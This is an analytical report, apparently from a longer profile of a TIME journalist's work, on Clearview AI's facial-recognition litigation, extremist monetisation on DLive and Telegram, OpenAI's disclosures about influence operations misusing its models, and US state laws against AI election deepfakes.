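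The article describes few legal limits on this work. Clearview said it vetted each country's human-rights record and laws, and consulted the US State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. These are the company's own checks, which citizens of Chile or Brazil cannot enforce. Ton-That said business in Latin America was "much easier since these tools are allowed". Ángela Alarcón of the digital-rights group Access Now said that companies like Clearview exploited weak data laws and regulators that lacked the means to stop abuses.

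Galarza Abizaid answered that people would give up a little privacy to recover a child, and many probably would. But police were already using the tool in credit-card fraud cases, where the argument is much weaker.

### Courts and regulators since 2024

European regulators have fined Clearview repeatedly but collected little. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* puts the fines at about €100 million. The headline overstates the action, because the Austrian privacy group noyb had filed a complaint in October 2025 and only prosecutors can bring charges. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports noyb's claim that Clearview has not paid the fines and ignores EU decisions because it has no office in the EU. A criminal case could make its managers personally liable.

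Bergengruen's 2023 article lists Austria among the countries that had deemed Clearview illegal, but the decision there was narrow. IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* reported that the Austrian regulator ordered the company to delete one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative, but did not fine it or impose a general ban.

Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 for collecting images of UK residents. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but Williams and colleagues overturned that decision in October 2025. They held that automatically collecting and sorting people's data for later use can count as monitoring their behaviour, even if no human is watching. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour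 and argues that an order to delete data could end its business.

Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the company's arguments, based on a filing by its opponent, the campaigning charity Privacy International. One of them is that work for foreign governments falls outside British data law. If the judges accept this argument, contracts like those in Ukraine and Latin America will help to protect Clearview from British regulators. If they reject it, a lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified.

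American law has restricted who Clearview can serve more than how it operates. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, the company agreed to a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database, except in compliance with an Illinois law on biometric data. A separate class action led to the deal that Bergengruen mentioned in June 2024. It would have given people whose faces are in the database a payment equivalent to 23% of the company if its owners sold it or listed it on the stock market.

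A district judge approved the deal in March 2025, but Hamilton and two other appeals judges threw it out on 13 July 2026. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the payment, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one. Nobody had represented that last group in the negotiations. The deal included no order to stop collecting faces. A bipartisan group of states had called this omission unfair, as Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported, but the judges did not object to it. The ruling reopened the case without deciding whether Clearview's collection of photographs was legal.

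### Which concerns have proved right

Critics said that Clearview used emergencies to win customers, and what happened in Ukraine supports their claim. TIME reported that the service was still free there in November 2023, but that Ukraine was paying for it by June 2024.

Clearview's database has kept growing despite the legal pressure. The company claimed 40 billion images in Bergengruen's first article and more than 50 billion in her second, and the National Law Review put the number above 60 billion in its account of the March 2025 settlement approval. In September 2026 Clearview was also testing a tool that uses a face match to search for a person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. With such a tool, an error about one person could also affect their family and colleagues.

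Misuse by officials is a proven risk, though the clearest examples come from elsewhere. Bergengruen reported that an Indiana police officer resigned in June 2024 after using Clearview for personal searches. Chatham House, a London research institute, recorded that a Buenos Aires court suspended the city's facial-recognition cameras in April 2022 over alleged unauthorised searches, and that another court later found the conditions of their use unconstitutional. Unlike Clearview, that system scanned passengers in stations, but the case shows that a Latin American court can intervene.

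The danger of false matches remains untested in Ukraine and Latin America. Bergengruen notes that Clearview had been criticized in the United States for misidentifying suspects, especially people of color, but she gives no error rate for the other places and describes no wrongful arrest there. Her sources there were mostly officials who liked the tool, and someone it had wrongly identified might never learn that a search had taken place. Avdieieva's fear that a government would use it against activists is just as hard to check without records of who searched for whom, and why.

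## Online extremism, influence operations and AI in elections

Before covering AI-generated propaganda, Bergengruen reported on people who spread propaganda without AI. Between 2019 and 2022, TIME's coverage of white nationalists, sellers of dubious Covid drugs and wartime propagandists repeatedly examined how the material reached an audience and who made money from it. Both questions mattered again when generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video on request, made such material cheap to produce.

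### White nationalist terrorism

On 3 August 2019, a gunman killed at least 22 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. Five days later, in the TIME article *We Are Being Eaten From Within*, Bergengruen and Hennigan (2019) asked why the federal government had been so slow to act against white nationalist violence.

The two reporters interviewed more than a dozen current and former law-enforcement and national-security officials. Their main finding was that the federal government had repeatedly set up offices to deal with far-right extremism and then cut them. In 2009 Daryl Johnson, an analyst at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote a report on the threat. Republicans attacked it as a political hit job, and Johnson said the number of analysts working on non-Islamic domestic terrorism fell from six to zero in 2010. Under Barack Obama, George Selim built up another office at the department,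 with 16 employees, 25 contractors and a budget of $21 million. The Trump administration gutted it. FBI officials said only 20% of the bureau's counterterrorism field agents worked on domestic cases.

Johnson and Selim were defending their own former offices, but others can check budgets and staff numbers against records. The link Bergengruen and Hennigan drew to Donald Trump's language is harder to establish. They compared the El Paso suspect's phrase "Hispanic invasion of Texas" with some 2,200 Trump campaign advertisements on Facebook that warned of an "invasion". They also reported that the suspect denied any connection.

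The suspect was at least the third that year to post a manifesto on the message board 8chan before an attack, and officials described a copycat effect in which each killer tried to outdo the last. The House Judiciary Committee's documents for a meeting on 6 September 2019 include a copy of the article, so it reached lawmakers within a month, though that doesn't show that it changed any policy.

TIME later investigated how online platforms helped such movements. One article, on Telegram, uses Bergengruen's interview with Mykhailo Fedorov. It is safer to credit the next two, on livestreaming and Covid drugs, to the magazine than to her.

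### Paid to stream, paid to prescribe

In August 2020, TIME investigated DLive, a small video-streaming platform where white nationalists had settled after YouTube and other large sites banned them. An anonymous analyst who tracked the accounts calculated that the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes had earned more than $140,000 there. According to public rankings by the analytics site Social Blade, eight of DLive's ten top earners that year were far-right commentators, white nationalists or conspiracy theorists.

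The payment system helps to explain why extremists came to DLive. Streamers there kept 90% of what viewers paid in subscriptions and donations, compared with 55% on YouTube and half on Twitch. (Elsewhere in the article TIME writes that DLive took no cut, perhaps describing earlier terms.) DLive also had reason to tolerate them, since Fuentes and 22 other extremists had 95% of the site's viewers at 10 p.m. on 29 June. A former employee said that the co-founder Charles Wayn did not want to remove such streamers "because they brought in numbers". Neither Wayn nor the company responded to TIME.

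Later research supported the finding about money. Megan Squire, a computer scientist whom TIME had quoted, supplied the data for the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Extremists Are Cashing in on a Youth-Targeted Gaming Website* (2020), which put the total at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Squire's *Monetizing Propaganda* (2021) linked DLive's popularity with extremists to its history of light moderation. The company acted against its best-known streamers only after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, nearly five months after TIME's article. Coda Story reported that Tim Gionet, a white nationalist, had streamed his entry into the building to 16,000 followers. DLive banned him two days later and permanently disabled Fuentes's account.

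The pandemic investigation traced payments by followers of America's Frontline Doctors, an anti-vaccine group that told them the authorities were suppressing effective treatments for Covid-19. The group sent them to a telemedicine site, where they paid $90 for a phone consultation. A doctor could prescribe hydroxychloroquine or ivermectin, drugs not shown to work against the disease, and an online pharmacy called Ravkoo arranged delivery. The Intercept (2021) obtained hundreds of thousands of records from Ravkoo and the telemedicine platform, and credited TIME with finding customers who had paid and never received a call.

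A House subcommittee opened an inquiry in autumn 2021. TIME connected the inquiry to its own investigation, while The Intercept's *House Coronavirus Committee Launches Investigation Into Organizations Pushing Hydroxychloroquine, Ivermectin* (2021) connected it to The Intercept's. The inquiry achieved little, and according to TIME's 2023 follow-up, *What Price Was My Father's Life Worth?*, the subcommittee ended it after the group ignored its requests for documents.

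A Nevada family cited TIME's 2021 investigation in a lawsuit against America's Frontline Doctors (AFLD) and the doctor who had prescribed hydroxychloroquine to Jeremy Parker. Parker died suddenly in February 2022, and the medical examiner attributed his death to the drug. The group answered that it was a civil-liberties organisation that did not treat patients, but TIME had kept copies of its website, which advertised "AFLD-trained physicians", and Parker's widow had a receipt labelled "America's Frontline Doctors Prescription". The doctor's lawyers argued that emergency pandemic law made her immune from the lawsuit.

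### Telegram's fake fact-checkers

TIME's *How Telegram Became the Digital Battlefield in the Russia-Ukraine War* (March 2022) describes Telegram as a platform with almost no gatekeeping and no algorithm deciding what users saw. Channel owners could turn off comments and broadcast to millions, and a button translated Russian posts into English. Ukrainian officials used these features to warn people about false stories, such as the claim that Zelensky had fled, before they spread.

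Russian propagandists used the same features. One channel, "The War on Fakes", posed as a fact-checking service and had more than 630,000 followers. Other accounts posed as war correspondents. When Telegram blocked Russian state media in the European Union, they moved to copies of their channels that were harder to track. Logically, a British company that counters misinformation, counted 8 million new subscriptions across 187 Russian-language news channels in the first weeks of the war. It was unclear how many of those subscribers wanted independent news and how many wanted propaganda. The historian Ian Garner told TIME that the information war had been "outsourced to a private company".

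The fake fact-checkers and correspondents needed no AI. They needed followers, and Telegram already had them.

### OpenAI's five operations

On 30 May 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its first account of influence operations that had used its tools. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually disguised campaign to sway public opinion. Bergengruen reported on the findings the same day in *OpenAI Says Russia, China, and Israel Are Using Its Tools for Foreign Influence Campaigns*, which relies mostly on OpenAI's account.

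OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five operations. It rated each on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, first to real people, then to news media and influencers, and finally into politics or policy. The details below come from OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024).

| Operation | Run by | Main uses of OpenAI's models | Rating | Signs of an audience |
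|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | People in Russia | Fixing code for automated posting on Telegram; short political comments | 1 | Very few comments got likes or replies |
| Doppelganger | A known Russian network | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; headlines | 2 | On the site 9GAG, 5–10 upvotes a post and 15–200 downvotes |
| Spamouflage | A known Chinese network | Research on social media; posts and articles; fixing code | 2 | For some posts, no visible viewers except OpenAI's investigators |
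| International Union of Virtual Media | An Iranian group | Writing, translating and proofreading articles; website tags | 2 | 10, 76 and 274 followers on three social networks |
| Zero Zeno | STOIC, an Israeli company | Articles, comments and invented personas | 2 | One YouTube channel's only video had no views |

Some operators were easy to expose because of their own mistakes. Bad Grammar posted messages in which the model refused a request, and Doppelganger posted a comment about Ukraine on a video about Gaza. Several operations tried to fake popularity by replying to their own posts. On 9GAG, other users called the accounts bots.

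Bergengruen's article matches OpenAI's account on the main points. She reported that no operation had reached a substantial audience, and she quoted Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, as saying that the threat showed "evolution, not revolution". She added from other sources that the US Treasury had linked Doppelganger to the Kremlin, and that Meta had removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts tied to STOIC the day before. Meta's action is the article's best outside support for OpenAI's account, because a second company had found the same firm on its own platforms.

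Bergengruen's article differs in small ways from OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). The headline names Israel beside Russia and China, as if the Israeli state were responsible, but both OpenAI's report and the body of the article attribute the activity to a commercial company. The headline omits Iran, and Bergengruen gives no details of the Iranian operation. She leaves out the Breakout ratings, which would have shown readers how small the campaigns were. She writes that Bad Grammar's Telegram bot created the comments, whereas OpenAI says its models wrote them and the code helped to post them.

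A larger limitation is that the evidence came from OpenAI, whose tools the operators had misused. Only the company could see what they typed into ChatGPT, and it had an interest in showing that it policed its product and that the misuse had done little harm. OpenAI published the web addresses of several operations, so outsiders could check part of its account, but they could not look for operations it had missed. Bergengruen attributes the findings to OpenAI throughout but quotes no independent researcher on whether they are credible.

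### Bigger audiences in 2026

The finding that influence operations reached small audiences held for more than two years. OpenAI's October 2024 report covered efforts to influence elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union, and none of those efforts went viral, according to SAN's *OpenAI*. Operators kept trying, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a Russian content farm that supplied posts to accounts that appeared to be spread around the world. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China.

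On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian campaign it called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it called "Bogus Bylines". It rated the Russian campaign 5 out of 6 and the Iranian one 4. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, these were the first high-impact campaigns the company had reported.

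The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They ran a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that local employees did real research for the center and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published was these employees' own work rather than AI text.

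According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators of this campaign used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. They did use it for some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

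Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, noted that those internal reports shed light on campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. But the operators were writing to their bosses and had reason to exaggerate their success. The fact-checks and denials are stronger evidence because the operators did not write them, though they show only that the claims circulated, not whether anyone changed their mind or their vote.

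The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The same operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments, as the operations of 2024 had done, and these again attracted little attention. The two efforts used the same people and the same tool, and differed only in how they reached readers. Editors who accepted the articles gave them an audience that the fake commenters lacked.

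OpenAI had warned in 2024 that an operation could reach the higher ratings if journalists, influencers or politicians unwittingly amplified it. Antoniuk reported that OpenAI said the 2026 campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The later evidence therefore supports the view Bergengruen quoted in 2024, that AI was helping propagandists do familiar things faster, more than it supports the reassurance about their reach.

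OpenAI's own view is also becoming less complete, because no single company can see the whole of a campaign that uses models from several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that operators increasingly combined several AI models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts that it seemed to intend for other models.

### The states' election laws

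Bergengruen's other 2024 article on the subject covered US states' efforts to stop AI-made election disinformation. TIME published it on 23 April as *States Scramble to Block AI Election Meddling*, and it also circulates as *States Race To Counter AI Fakes Before the 2024 Election*. By then, lawmakers in 39 states had introduced or passed more than 100 bills with provisions against such disinformation, according to the Voting Rights Lab, a group that follows voting legislation. By June the group was tracking 118 bills, according to its *New State Legislative Efforts to Stem the Tide of AI-Generated Election Disinformation* (2024).

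Most of the measures she described either required campaigns to label AI-made material or punished deception. Florida's bill prescribed a disclaimer for political advertisements, and Wisconsin set a $1,000 fine for campaign-affiliated groups that omitted one. New Mexico required disclosure and also made it a crime to use AI content to deceive voters intentionally. Minnesota had gone further in 2023 by banning AI content meant to hurt a candidate within 90 days of an election. Washington let candidates sue for damages, and Arizona was considering something similar.

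The article draws mainly on three chief state election officials, Maggie Toulouse Oliver of New Mexico, Steve Simon of Minnesota and Steve Hobbs of Washington. Simon said there had been "very little pushback". Because all three are Democrats, their statements alone would be weak evidence for the article's claim of bipartisan support, but Florida's Republican legislature had also passed a bill.

TIME reported three doubts about the laws:

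- **Free speech.** A law broad enough to catch deepfakes may also catch satire and ordinary political attacks. Toulouse Oliver said New Mexico had required malicious intent for this reason.
- **Enforcement.** Experts found some of the wording ambiguous. A person can make a fake in a few clicks, while officials may need days or weeks to verify and trace it.
- **Coverage.** Wisconsin's law did not apply to groups without ties to a campaign, and Hobbs admitted that Washington's did little against foreign governments.

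Bergengruen quotes no opponent of the bills, so her readers learn of the free-speech objection mainly from officials who thought they had dealt with it. But by September 2024, bills in Alaska, Oklahoma, Louisiana and other states had died in committee or been vetoed, according to Axios' *Half of U.S. states seek to crack down on AI in elections* (2024). Some of the laws that passed exempted satire or labelled material. Alix Fraser of the nonprofit Issue One told Axios that many proposals covered too short a period, because major races last much longer.

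In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of a new California law against deceptive election deepfakes on constitutional grounds, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The video's maker and a state legislator also challenged Minnesota's law. In January 2025 a federal judge there refused to suspend it on procedural grounds, without deciding whether it was constitutional.

OpenAI's 2026 findings appear to strengthen Hobbs's doubt about foreign governments. A disclaimer rule works on a campaign that regulators can identify and that has a reason to comply. The operators of "Dark Clark" used virtual private networks to hide that they were in Russia, and named an invented woman as head of their institute.
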